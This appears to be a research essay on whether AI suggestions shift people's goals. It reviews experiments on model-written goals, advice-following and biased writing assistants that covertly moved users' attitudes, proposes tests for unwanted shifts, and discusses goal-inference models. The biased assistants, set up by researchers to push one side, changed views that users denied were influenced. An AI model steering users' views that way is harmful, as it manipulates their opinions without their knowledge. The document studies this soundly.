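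This doesn't mean that an AI system's suggestions have no influence on goals. The guidance chatbot already showed people general examples, and the suggestions replaced them, so the experiment compared tailored examples with general ones. The specificity scores also don't measure what a goal is about. They could have stayed the same even if the suggestions had persuaded every would-be marathon runner to take up cycling instead.

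People who used the chatbot with all three features reported a lower intention to act than those who got two fixed messages ($p = 0.005$). Schimpf, Maier and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have made the effort more obvious, or that the chatbot left people feeling less in control. They add that lower commitment could keep someone from sticking with an unsuitable goal. Dewey's walker similarly gave up on the lake after looking closely at the ditch. But the sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes and the researchers didn't follow up, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later dropped or replaced their goals.

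### Goals that a model writes

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger intervention, in which a model wrote people's goals for them. The preregistered experiment involved 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions for 2026. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three goals based on that reflection. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection, and had to retype them word for word.

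The model's goals scored 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), and people's own goals scored 3.70. But people thought much less of the model's goals.

| Average rating (1–7) | Own goals | Model's goals | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the goals are mine | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
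| Feeling that the goals are mine, two weeks later | 5.84 | 4.23 | 1.15 |
| Commitment, two weeks later | 5.67 | 4.35 | 0.93 |

After two weeks, 332 people returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those whose goals the model had written.

These results suggest a limit on how easily an AI system can give people new goals. Having a well-written goal for two weeks did almost nothing to make people feel it was their own. But people didn't reject the model's goals outright. On average, they rated the goals above the midpoint for matching what they truly wanted, and nearly half the group acted on two or more.

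Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to authorship, because both groups had written the same kind of reflection. But the model also chose what the goals were about, which could explain the difference too. A man who wrote about a lonely year might want to see his brother more often but receive a measurable plan to attend two social events a month. He would report that the goal didn't feel like his and might well ignore it, whoever had written it. The researchers' statistical analysis found that feelings of ownership account for much of the effect, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, since a goal with the wrong content will also feel less like one's own.

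A better test would have everyone write their own goals first, then have a model reword half of the goals without changing their aims. If people still felt less ownership of the reworded goals, authorship would be the cause. The original versions would also show how far the model had moved each person from what they first wanted.

In practice, people can argue with a chatbot or ask it for something else, but participants in this experiment could not. Leon's users could, and they were about as committed to their goals as people who had set goals without Leon. Taking part in the conversation is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to show that it was the cause.

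### Advice that people follow

Acting on a proposal is another possible sign that it has influenced someone. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a question of health, career or relationships, under one of eight sets of instructions. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

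The chatbot also gave advice to the control group, who discussed hobbies. The 16-point gap therefore measures the effect of discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby, and doesn't show the effect of getting advice compared with getting none. It's also hard to know what "followed" means when people report it themselves.

Following advice usually serves a goal the person already has. Someone who stops drinking coffee at noon to sleep better has changed their method, but someone who asks how to get promoted and ends up retraining as a nurse may have changed their goal. Luettgau and colleagues counted both kinds of change as following advice. They found that people were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests that some of it was new to them. But this is a correlation, and surprising advice can change a person's method without changing their goal.

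The advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Well-being doesn't directly measure whether the advice served people's goals, because a difficult conversation with a manager may get someone what they want without making them happier within three weeks.

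*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when the system gave bad reasons for it. This is some evidence that people respond to the reasons for a proposal as well as to the proposal itself. Luettgau and colleagues, however, found that people were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, with rates above 60% for both.

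### Opinions after writing with an AI system

The best evidence that an AI system's output can move people in a particular direction concerns opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the GPT-3 era in which 1,506 people were asked to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's side. Their answers to a survey afterwards also moved towards that side.

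The paragraphs may be more relevant to goals than the survey, because the position a writer argues for is part of what the writer wants to achieve. Because people were assigned at random, the results show that the assistant changed the position some of them argued for. But a writer can accept a suggested sentence to finish sooner, without caring much which side it supports.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Attitudes again moved towards the position the assistant favoured. Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and that attitudes shifted even when people didn't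 accept the suggested text.

The effect was larger than when people read similar suggestions as static text. In their preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the influence to people working the biased views into their own writing. The abstract of the published version, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, concludes only that making the biased information easier to recall doesn't fully explain the effect. This more cautious claim is easier to defend if people who ignored the suggestions also shifted their views.

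In the second experiment, some people learned about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Most people thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

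In research on goals, interviewers often ask users whether a proposal changed what they wanted, but these experiments suggest that many would say no even if it had. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids relying on their answers.

The size of these effects can't be applied directly to goals. The researchers set up the assistants to argue for one side, whereas an image generator that defaults to glass and concrete gives no arguments for them. But people probably have firmer views about the death penalty than about the lighting in a picture of a coffee shop, so their preferences about the picture might be easier to change. The net effect of these two differences is unknown. The researchers also surveyed participants' attitudes right after the writing, so the results don't show how long the shifts last.

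### Products and sameness

AI proposals could also narrow what people make without anyone feeling that their goal had changed. A designer may keep returning to features of the first image they see, or many designers may produce similar work because they all use the same model. To show the second effect, researchers have to compare different people's work. If 50 café owners each get a picture with a chalkboard and hanging plants, each may be satisfied, and only someone who looked at all 50 pictures would notice how similar they are.

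*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with apps. Its 300 participants each chose one of three goals (walking more, eating more healthily or spending less time on screens). Claude Sonnet 5 generated an app for each of 240 participants, and the other 60 got a fixed app. The same few components kept appearing in the generated apps, mostly reminders, feedback on activity and self-monitoring.

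But participants picked features from a menu of seven that included all three of those components. The fixed app was the same for everyone, so it doesn't show how varied people's designs would have been without a model. The apps may have looked alike because of the model or the menu, or because most people who want to walk more would like a reminder.

The experiment also let half of the people with generated apps revise them by describing changes in ordinary language. This had no detectable effect on how people rated the app or whether they intended to use it. With 120 people in each group, the experiment would have reliably detected only differences of about $d = 0.36$ or more, so a small benefit remains possible. Among those who could revise, people who did so more often were less satisfied, perhaps because dissatisfied people have more to revise. The most common request was for another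 feature, which adds to the app without changing the goal of walking more.

Researchers could test whether image generators cause fixation by adapting Jansson and Smith's design. They would give everyone the same brief, randomly assign people to use a generator, an ordinary image search or neither, and count how many features of the first pictures appear in the final designs. Asking people afterwards whether each copied feature was a requirement would show which ones had become part of the goal.

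### A direct test of path dependence

None of these experiments tests whether people who start with the same goal end up with different goals after seeing different proposals. Chi and colleagues followed up with participants after two weeks, but asked them to recall their goals from the first session, not to state their current ones. The co-writing studies randomly assigned the direction of the suggestions, but measured opinions rather than goals. Molinaro and colleagues call for long-term research on how AI assistance affects the objectives people pursue and how they revise them.

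A direct test would combine parts of these designs. Several hundred people who each need a picture for the coffee-shop leaflet would state what they want, list their requirements and rank the same dozen test pictures. The ranking is necessary because two people can both write "cosy" and mean different things. Researchers would then randomly assign each person a series of proposals to look at. Afterwards, and again a week later, everyone would restate their goal and rank the test pictures.

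Measuring people's aims at the start is useful even with random assignment, because it shows who changed as well as whether the groups differ. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* illustrates this with a simpler task. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of those where it matched. Those judgements had a correct answer, however, and people who defer to an AI system about faces may not defer to it about what they want.

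An experiment could vary the proposals in two ways. It could show one group cafés and the other tea houses, but then the groups might differ only because the first never thought of a tea house. Or it could show both groups the same pictures in a different order. Both would then have the same information by the end, so any difference would have to come from the order, for example because the early pictures set the standard for the later ones. A study that included both versions could estimate how much of the path dependence comes from options people never saw.

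Another group should restate its goal without seeing any proposals, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next and ten minutes of thought can change a person's goal even if they see no picture.

The study would have to be fairly large. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other ended up wanting a café, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If the figures were 55% and 45%, it would take about 400 per group. Chi and colleagues lost 29% of their participants within two weeks, and at that rate a researcher would have to start with more than 560 people in each group to finish with 400.

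A fixed series of pictures doesn't respond to what users say, as real systems do. Researchers could instead let people talk to an image generator that has a hidden, randomly chosen instruction, such as to use warm interiors whenever a request leaves the style open. This is closer to ordinary use, but the instruction would apply less often to people who make more detailed requests.

Choosing the brief involves a similar trade-off. If the researchers assign it, all participants start with the same goal, but they may not care enough about an imaginary coffee shop to resist changing that goal. People with real shops care more, but they start with different goals, so random assignment makes the groups alike only on average.

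At the end of the final session, the researchers could show each group the pictures that only the other group had seen, then ask for the goal again. If the groups then wanted the same things, most of the earlier difference was probably due to options they hadn't known about. If one group still wanted cafés and the other tea houses, the first pictures had an influence that more information did not undo.

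## How to tell useful exploration from an unwanted shift

An experiment could show that early proposals changed someone's goal without showing whether the change was good for them. Suppose the designer who moved from minimalism to accessibility was working on a clinic's website, and changed course after seeing that patients with poor eyesight would struggle to read the drafts. Now suppose a retired teacher wants to write a thorough history of her street, using council records and interviews. The AI system keeps generating a two-page article of amusing anecdotes, and after the sixth version she decides that she wants a short, cheerful article. Most people would call the designer's change useful exploration and suspect that the teacher has lost something.

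An unwanted shift is a change of goal that the person would reject if they saw how it came about. This definition doesn't settle the teacher's case. She likes the article now that the project is finished, but she might have been dismayed by it at the start, and the definition doesn't specify which reaction counts. There are at least six alternative tests, and all of them get some cases wrong.

### Does the person endorse the new goal?

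By this test, a change is acceptable if the person approves of the new goal after thinking it over. The main argument for the test is that the person has to live with the goal, and anyone else who judged it would be substituting their own values. The test also discounts passing impulses. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a psychological distinction between the long-term preferences people express and immediate desires they often regret. A user's next click may reflect either, whereas asking for their considered view is at least an attempt to separate the two.

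The political theorist Jon Elster described a serious problem for this test in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People's preferences can adjust to what is available without their deciding to change them, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and comes to think they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive and contrasts this process with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. Someone may sincerely endorse an adaptive preference, and more reflection may not help if they still see the same few options.

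Kanwal and Tran mention a more serious version of the problem, citing feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care, risk and standing up for themselves. An AI system that keeps producing anecdotes is a much weaker constraint, but it can shape preferences in a similar way. Lowering one's standards is sensible when a goal is out of reach, but the teacher's history was still achievable, even though the drafts she happened to get didn't provide it.

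### Can people's reasons show that they endorse it?

Research on choice blindness casts doubt on whether a user's explanation for wanting a café shows that they endorse that goal. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported later. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of their reasons referred to features that only the rejected face had.

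Similar results hold for moral opinions, which people may care about more than strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements, on topics such as government surveillance of email. They then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked people to explain their ratings. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. People noticed more often when they had stronger opinions on a statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original rating was at an extreme of the scale.

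These explanations can have lasting effects. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people came to believe they had given answers they hadn't and made up reasons for those answers, and their attitudes then changed. An AI system could produce the same conditions by accident. If it wrongly summarises a request for a tea house as a request for a café and asks what the user likes about cafés, the user may supply reasons and come to believe them.

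More recent evidence suggests that people notice more swaps than they report at the time. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two computerised experiments with 64 people in total. People choosing between colour photographs reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and 92% counting those they identified afterwards. With black-and-white faces, the figures were 60% and 72%. People's pupils also widened when they saw swaps they didn't report until later, which suggests surprise. Some kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others because they assumed the swap was part of the experiment.

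The researchers revealed the manipulation before they asked people to identify the swaps, so guesses and hindsight may have raised the later figures. People may also be less likely to notice a card trick than a swap on a screen. But even if most people notice, their explanations are weak evidence that they endorse the choice. Ten participants in the colour-photograph experiment never mentioned a swap at the time, though all ten later said they had noticed. Eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. A user may likewise justify a new goal because the system asked them to, without wanting that goal.

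### Would the earlier self have approved?

If a person's approval after their goal has changed is unreliable, a system could instead describe the possible new goal at the start, and the change would count as acceptable only if the person approved of it then. This would protect the teacher, who would probably have refused to settle for anecdotes, but it would also rule out some of the best changes people make.

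In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. Callard argues that such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of the value and an awareness that it is only partial. Before they change, they can approve of trying to, but they can't yet judge the result.

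L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences, such as having a child, that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. Prospective parents can't know what parenthood will be like for them, so they can't simply check it against their present preferences. It is also unclear why those preferences should count for more than the ones they will have later. Callard objects that treating such changes as the result of one decision leaves out the gradual work people do to become parents.

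A session with an image generator will transform few people in Paul's sense, but Callard's emphasis on work is relevant to ordinary use. Someone who asks an AI system to challenge their taste in typography, then practises until they can see why spacing matters, has agreed in advance to be changed and has done much of the work themselves. The teacher did neither. The coffee-shop user didn't ask for a change of taste either, but their move to a café may still be harmless. Approval of the process counts in favour of a change, but we can't require it in every case.

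### Did relevant information cause the change?

By this test, a change is acceptable if the person made it because they learned something true that gives them a reason to prefer the new goal. The designer's change passes because they learned that pale grey text is hard for patients to read. The test also distinguishes between a user who sees a muddy test print and learns that quality matters, and one who is swayed by a decoy. It doesn't require us to trust the designer's earlier or later self more, since the earlier designer could have learned the same fact and seen why it mattered.

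True information can still mislead if someone selects it badly. Suppose the system tells the teacher that the council's records are incomplete, that interviews take hours to transcribe and that most local histories sell few copies. All of this may be true and relevant. But if the system never mentions that the local archivist helps amateurs for free, she may give up a project that she would have continued had she known.

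The test is also too strict about taste. A user with no view about the light in a picture may see a version at dusk and come to like it. No fact makes dusk better than dawn, but this change doesn't need correcting. If we required information for every change, most of the preferences people form while making pictures or music would count as unwanted shifts.

### Did the person notice the influence, and could they have resisted it?

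This test is closest to Fourati and colleagues' distinction between influence, which they consider unavoidable, and manipulation, which undermines a person's ability to "recognize, inspect, contest, or redirect that influence". Respecting the user's authority therefore means ensuring that they can keep questioning and redirecting how their goals develop, even if their first goal changes.

The argument for this test is that a person who sees an influence and could refuse it is partly responsible for going along with it. This test also covers matters of taste, where the information test is too strict. For example, the user who came to like the dusk picture could have asked for something else at any time.

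But people often fail to notice harmless influence. The coffee-shop user may never realise that a worn armchair in the third image made them want a café, and a test that requires noticing would wrongly count this change as unwanted. People who do notice an influence also can't always resist it. In the co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about an assistant's bias didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants who noticed a swap didn't necessarily object to it.

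A person can feel in control while a default steers them, so asking users whether they feel in control doesn't separate useful exploration from an unwanted shift. Iyer and colleagues found that people who felt more able to shape a language model's output also felt more in control of the experience and reported greater gains in what they could do. These findings are useful for understanding how people experience AI systems, but the survey measured only perceptions.

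The definition of manipulation doesn't clearly cover the teacher's case. She could have rejected the anecdotes or opened a new chat, and the system may have produced them only because short articles were its default. On the other hand, seeing six similar drafts may have made it harder for her to recognise the influence. Even if that isn't manipulation, she may have given up something she would have wanted to keep. A company could therefore avoid manipulating its users and still cause many unwanted shifts.

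### Would other reasonable proposals have led to the same goal?

Let $Q$ be the set of reasonable series of proposals a person could have seen, and let $G(q)$ be the goal they would have reached after seeing series $q$. A change passes this test if $G(q)$ is the same for nearly every $q$ in $Q$. The goal then depends on the person and the task rather than on which drafts they saw. The test doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, and its result for the teacher is plausible. She might well have kept her original goal if one of her six drafts had been a good outline of a full history, which suggests that her change fails the test.

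The test fails when several goals would be good for the person. The coffee-shop user might have been equally happy with a tea house, and choosing the café because it came up first does them no harm. If some goals form during interaction, as Fourati and colleagues hold, then path dependence alone doesn't make a change unwanted. Many people choose a career because of a teacher they happened to have, and not all of those choices are unwanted shifts.

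A user's new goal can also look robust only because AI systems keep suggesting similar things. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which users' goals narrow too early around a few options, framings or criteria that the system makes prominent. The name comes from mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. Target collapse would lead different users towards similar goals. If every available image generator fills coffee shops with chalkboards and hanging plants, nearly every series of images will lead a user to the same sort of café, so that goal will look robust.

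To avoid this, $Q$ would have to include proposals that current systems rarely generate, such as a human illustrator's sketches. Fifty café owners may all want readable signs because readable signs bring in customers, so similar goals alone aren't evidence of target collapse. To establish target collapse, a researcher would need to show that the owners' goals become more varied when the proposals do. Fourati and colleagues present target collapse as a risk but don't measure it.

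### Does the new goal still serve the broader purpose?

By this test, a change is acceptable if the new goal serves the person's reason for having the old one at least as well. If the coffee-shop user wants a leaflet that brings in local people, and a café picture does this better than glass and concrete, the change is acceptable. This is often easier to check than whether the person endorses the new goal. In this case, they could print both leaflets and count the customers each one brings in.

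Whether the change was useful depends on which purpose we judge it by. If the teacher wanted her neighbours to take an interest in the street, a two-page article of anecdotes may work better than a 200-page history. But if she also wanted to find out whether she could still do serious research, the article doesn't serve that purpose at all. Her first request may not have mentioned either purpose, and a system that had information only about the neighbours would not detect a problem.

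People also sometimes have good reason to abandon the purpose itself. Suppose someone asks an AI system to plan a lavish wedding to impress their relatives. When they see the seating plans and costs, they realise they don't care what their relatives think, and ask for lunch with ten friends instead. The change fails this test because the lunch won't impress the relatives, even though giving up that purpose may be the change's main benefit.

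### Can the person undo the change?

A change passes the last test if the person could return to the old goal with reasonable effort. Fourati and colleagues recommend that systems let users go back to earlier states and preserve alternative directions. This makes sense because nobody can reliably identify unwanted shifts in advance, and if returning is easy, a mistake about the goal wastes an afternoon rather than a year.

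But saving an old draft doesn't preserve the wish to continue with it. The teacher can reopen her original outline tomorrow and feel no interest in it. She may also have less time than she thinks, because some of the neighbours she meant to interview are in their nineties.

Reversibility is also a poor guide to whether a change was good. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences, which tend to reverse when the missing option returns, with preferences people form through experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and has come to prefer the city, won't lose that preference just by moving back to the country. Similarly, the designer can restore the pale grey text but can't easily forget that patients struggle to read it. The designer's change is therefore harder to undo than the teacher's, and more likely to be good.

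This makes reversibility more useful as a safeguard than as a test. But restoring a missing option can help explain a change that has already happened. If someone then quickly returns to their old goal, the lack of that option was probably one reason they gave it up.

### What Kanwal and Tran require

Kanwal and Tran propose five "meta-preferences", which are conditions on how an AI system may change people's preferences. Several of them resemble the six tests.

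| Condition | What it requires | What someone would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values stays within a limit | A way to measure each kind of preference and how far they conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person doesn't strongly prefer a readily available alternative to what happened | The person's later judgement and a list of alternatives |
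| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within set limits of how they would have developed under a baseline | An estimate of what would have happened under the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow, on average | The relevant beliefs and good evidence about them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it protects their future options | A measure of the system's uncertainty and of the person's options |

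Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the first test. Kanwal and Tran use the person's final preferences, $\theta_T$, to evaluate the whole course of events, $\tau$, and require the resulting dissatisfaction to stay below a tolerance. If the system has lowered the person's ambitions, $\theta_T$ already reflects this. Judged by inner coherence, the teacher's change may even seem better, since dropping the history ended the conflict between her ambition and her impatience. By contrast, Callard's music student, who would rather listen to something else, becomes more conflicted by aspiring to a new taste.

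Bounded influence is the only one of the five that limits preference change directly. It uses the gap

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the system's way of acting, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, and $d$ measures distance. Kanwal and Tran limit both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time.

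Because the formula compares averages, it can miss path dependence completely. Suppose $-1$ means that a user wants a tea house, $+1$ means that they want a café, and the baseline leaves them at 0. A system tosses a coin to choose whether to show only cafés or only tea houses, and the user always ends up wanting what they are shown. Their average final preference is $(-1 + 1)/2 = 0$, so the gap is zero, although what the system showed determined what they want. Averaging the distance from the baseline in each case would instead give 1.

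Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each moment as a limit on how fast preferences change, but $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far preferences are from the baseline at time $t$, not how far they have moved since the previous step. A limit of 0.5 therefore allows a sudden jump of 0.4 from the baseline but rules out a change of 0.6 spread over ten years. Comparing the distances from the baseline at successive steps would come closer to limiting speed.

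The paper doesn't specify the measures, the tolerances, the baseline or how to estimate factual error, and describes these as open research questions. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because the teacher might never have started her history without an AI system but might have finished it with a good human tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing some educational systems with a human tutor. They also recognise that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, since leaving those preferences alone may do harm.

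Some conditions are easier to check than others. Random assignment could show how much a system changes preferences across a group, but not how far it moved a particular person, because nobody can observe the same person with and without it. Epistemic integrity is the most practical condition to check when a change depends on a factual belief. If the teacher now thinks that amateurs can't write street histories, she can look for examples of amateurs who have. To check reflective endorsement, researchers could show people a record of how their goal changed and ask about it some weeks later, though the interaction would still influence their preferences. These checks would be excessive for most leaflets, and Kanwal and Tran say that the requirements should increase with a system's influence.

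### Applying the tests to the designer and the teacher

| Test | Designer chooses accessibility | Teacher chooses anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the new goal | Yes | Yes, perhaps because she saw nothing better |
| Changed because of relevant information | Yes, the pale text was hard to read | No, the drafts mainly showed what the system tends to write |
| Noticed the influence and could have resisted | Probably | Could have resisted, but may not have noticed |
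| Other proposals would have led to the same goal | Probably, if most drafts made the problem visible | Probably not |
| Broader purpose still served | Yes, if the site is for patients | Yes for interesting her neighbours, no for doing serious research |
| Can undo the change | The layout, but not easily the change of mind | Fairly easily, while the witnesses are alive |

Endorsement doesn't separate the two cases, and the teacher's change does better on reversibility. The cases differ most clearly on the information and other-proposals tests, but these two tests can also give conflicting results. If only one draft happened to have dark text, and the designer would never otherwise have thought about readability, their new goal fails the other-proposals test but passes the information test. The information test is the better guide here, because the patients' difficulty is real however the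 designer discovered it.

Suppose instead that the archive is closed for a year and the teacher wants something to hand out at a street party in six weeks. The short article is then the sensible choice, even though the drafts swayed her toward it before she knew about the archive. A system that pushed her back to the history to correct for the drafts' influence would leave her worse off. It would do better to tell her about the archive and let her choose the article for a good reason.

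Suppose instead that the archive is open and there is no deadline. The system could show her an outline of the full history next to the article, with an honest estimate of the work, and tell her that all six of its earlier drafts were the easier kind. If she went back to the history, she had probably given it up because she hadn't seen a good example of one. If she kept the article, she would at least have compared it with what she was giving up, though six rounds of anecdotes may have made the article feel like the natural choice. The outline would also be a proposal, and it could lead her into months of work she would rather not do.

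## Inferring a goal that the interaction may change

To decide whether to show the teacher an outline or another page of anecdotes, a system has to estimate what she wants. Goal inference means estimating this from what a person says, chooses and does. AI alignment researchers study it with mathematical models of a person and a "robot", which can be any artificial agent. In these models a goal is a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. Two influential models assume that this formula never changes.

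### Inferring a fixed goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour close to the best choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that watching people act efficiently is a poor way to learn from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

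Instead of watching the person, the robot plays a game with them in which both receive the person's reward. At the start, only the person observes $\theta$, the numbers that determine the reward function, while the robot assigns a probability to each possible $\theta$. In every round, both see the state of the world $s$, the person chooses an action $a^H$, the robot chooses an action $a^R$, and both receive $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Because they share this reward, the robot benefits from learning $\theta$ and the person benefits from teaching it.

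In the paper's example, a person makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are then worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person acting alone would make two staples. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less but gives the robot clearer information about their preferences.

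This requires the person to know $\theta$ before the game begins, and the game's definition makes $\theta$ static. If the images gave the coffee-shop user the idea of a café, neither assumption holds. Within the model, a proposal can change the robot's information about the person but not what the person wants, so the model builds in the view that the goal was latent all along.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, extend goal inference to explicit instructions. Their engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, and her formula gives lava an arbitrary score. They propose that the robot should treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the setting she had in mind:

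$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big).$$

$\tilde w$ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, $w^*$ is the set she really holds, and $\tilde M$ is the setting she imagined. The expectation is how well the robot would do by Alice's real standard if it followed $\tilde w$ in that setting, and $\phi(\xi)$ describes the route it takes. A larger $\beta$ means Alice is better at writing instructions. Because $\tilde M$ contains no lava, a formula that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same route there, so Alice's instruction gives the robot no reason to favour either.

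In the leaflet example, "modern coffee shop" is good evidence about the places the user had in mind when they typed it, but much weaker evidence about whether they want an empty room of polished concrete. A system that reasoned this way wouldn't conclude that the user had asked for concrete.

In the simulated tests, a robot using this method avoided lava more reliably than one that followed the formula literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did this by planning for the worst reward function that was still plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. An image generator with the same caution would never show the café, because the user's request gave no evidence that they would like it. The researchers expect that using the robot's uncertainty to ask follow-up questions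 will work better.

Alice resembles the business students who recognised objectives they had left off their lists, because she always wanted to avoid lava but forgot to mention it. Inverse reward design is a method for recovering such omissions, but it does not account for a designer who comes to like lava after seeing it for the first time.

### A person who is still learning

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a student thesis, objects that both inverse reinforcement learning and the cooperative version leave out people who don't know their reward function in advance. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a choice between options whose average payoffs are unknown at first. In each round of the assistive version, the person asks the robot for an option, the robot decides which one to provide,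 and only the person sees the resulting reward.

If a user knows what they like and only sometimes asks for the wrong thing, the robot can simply provide whatever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from the robot's mistakes is then finite. But the same rule can fail permanently if the user is still learning what they like.

For example, suppose the coffee-shop user knows that modern interiors satisfy them half the time but doesn't know that cafés would satisfy them 80% of the time. They ask for a café once, and after that for whichever style has the better record. In one session in five, the first café image disappoints them and they go back to asking for modern interiors. If the system shows the most requested style, with ties going to the latest request, the user never sees another café. On average, they then get three fewer good images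 in every ten than they would have with cafés.

The remedy is to keep showing every style, but less and less often, and otherwise to show the one the user has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that this eventually settles on the best style if the user most often requests the one with the best record so far. The model therefore gives a reason to make proposals that nobody requested, because a system that shows only what people ask for can keep them from learning what else they would have asked for.

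They also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total reward, compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the right model of the person | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats what worked, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
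| In proportion to the chance that an option is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the person already knew what they liked did harm in four of the five cases. The exception was the fourth strategy, which other researchers use to model how people behave in such tasks, so the result is less alarming in practice than it first appears. Even with that strategy, the wrong assumption roughly halved the benefit. A wrong model of learning could also do harm. With the first strategy, for instance, only the robot trained for it helped.

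People who choose well aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats whatever worked and otherwise switches will keep making poor choices when alone. But a robot that knows this rule can tell from each request whether they liked the last option, so it can work out every reward and choose almost as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. A user who reacts plainly to each image may therefore be easier to help than one with better judgement who says little.

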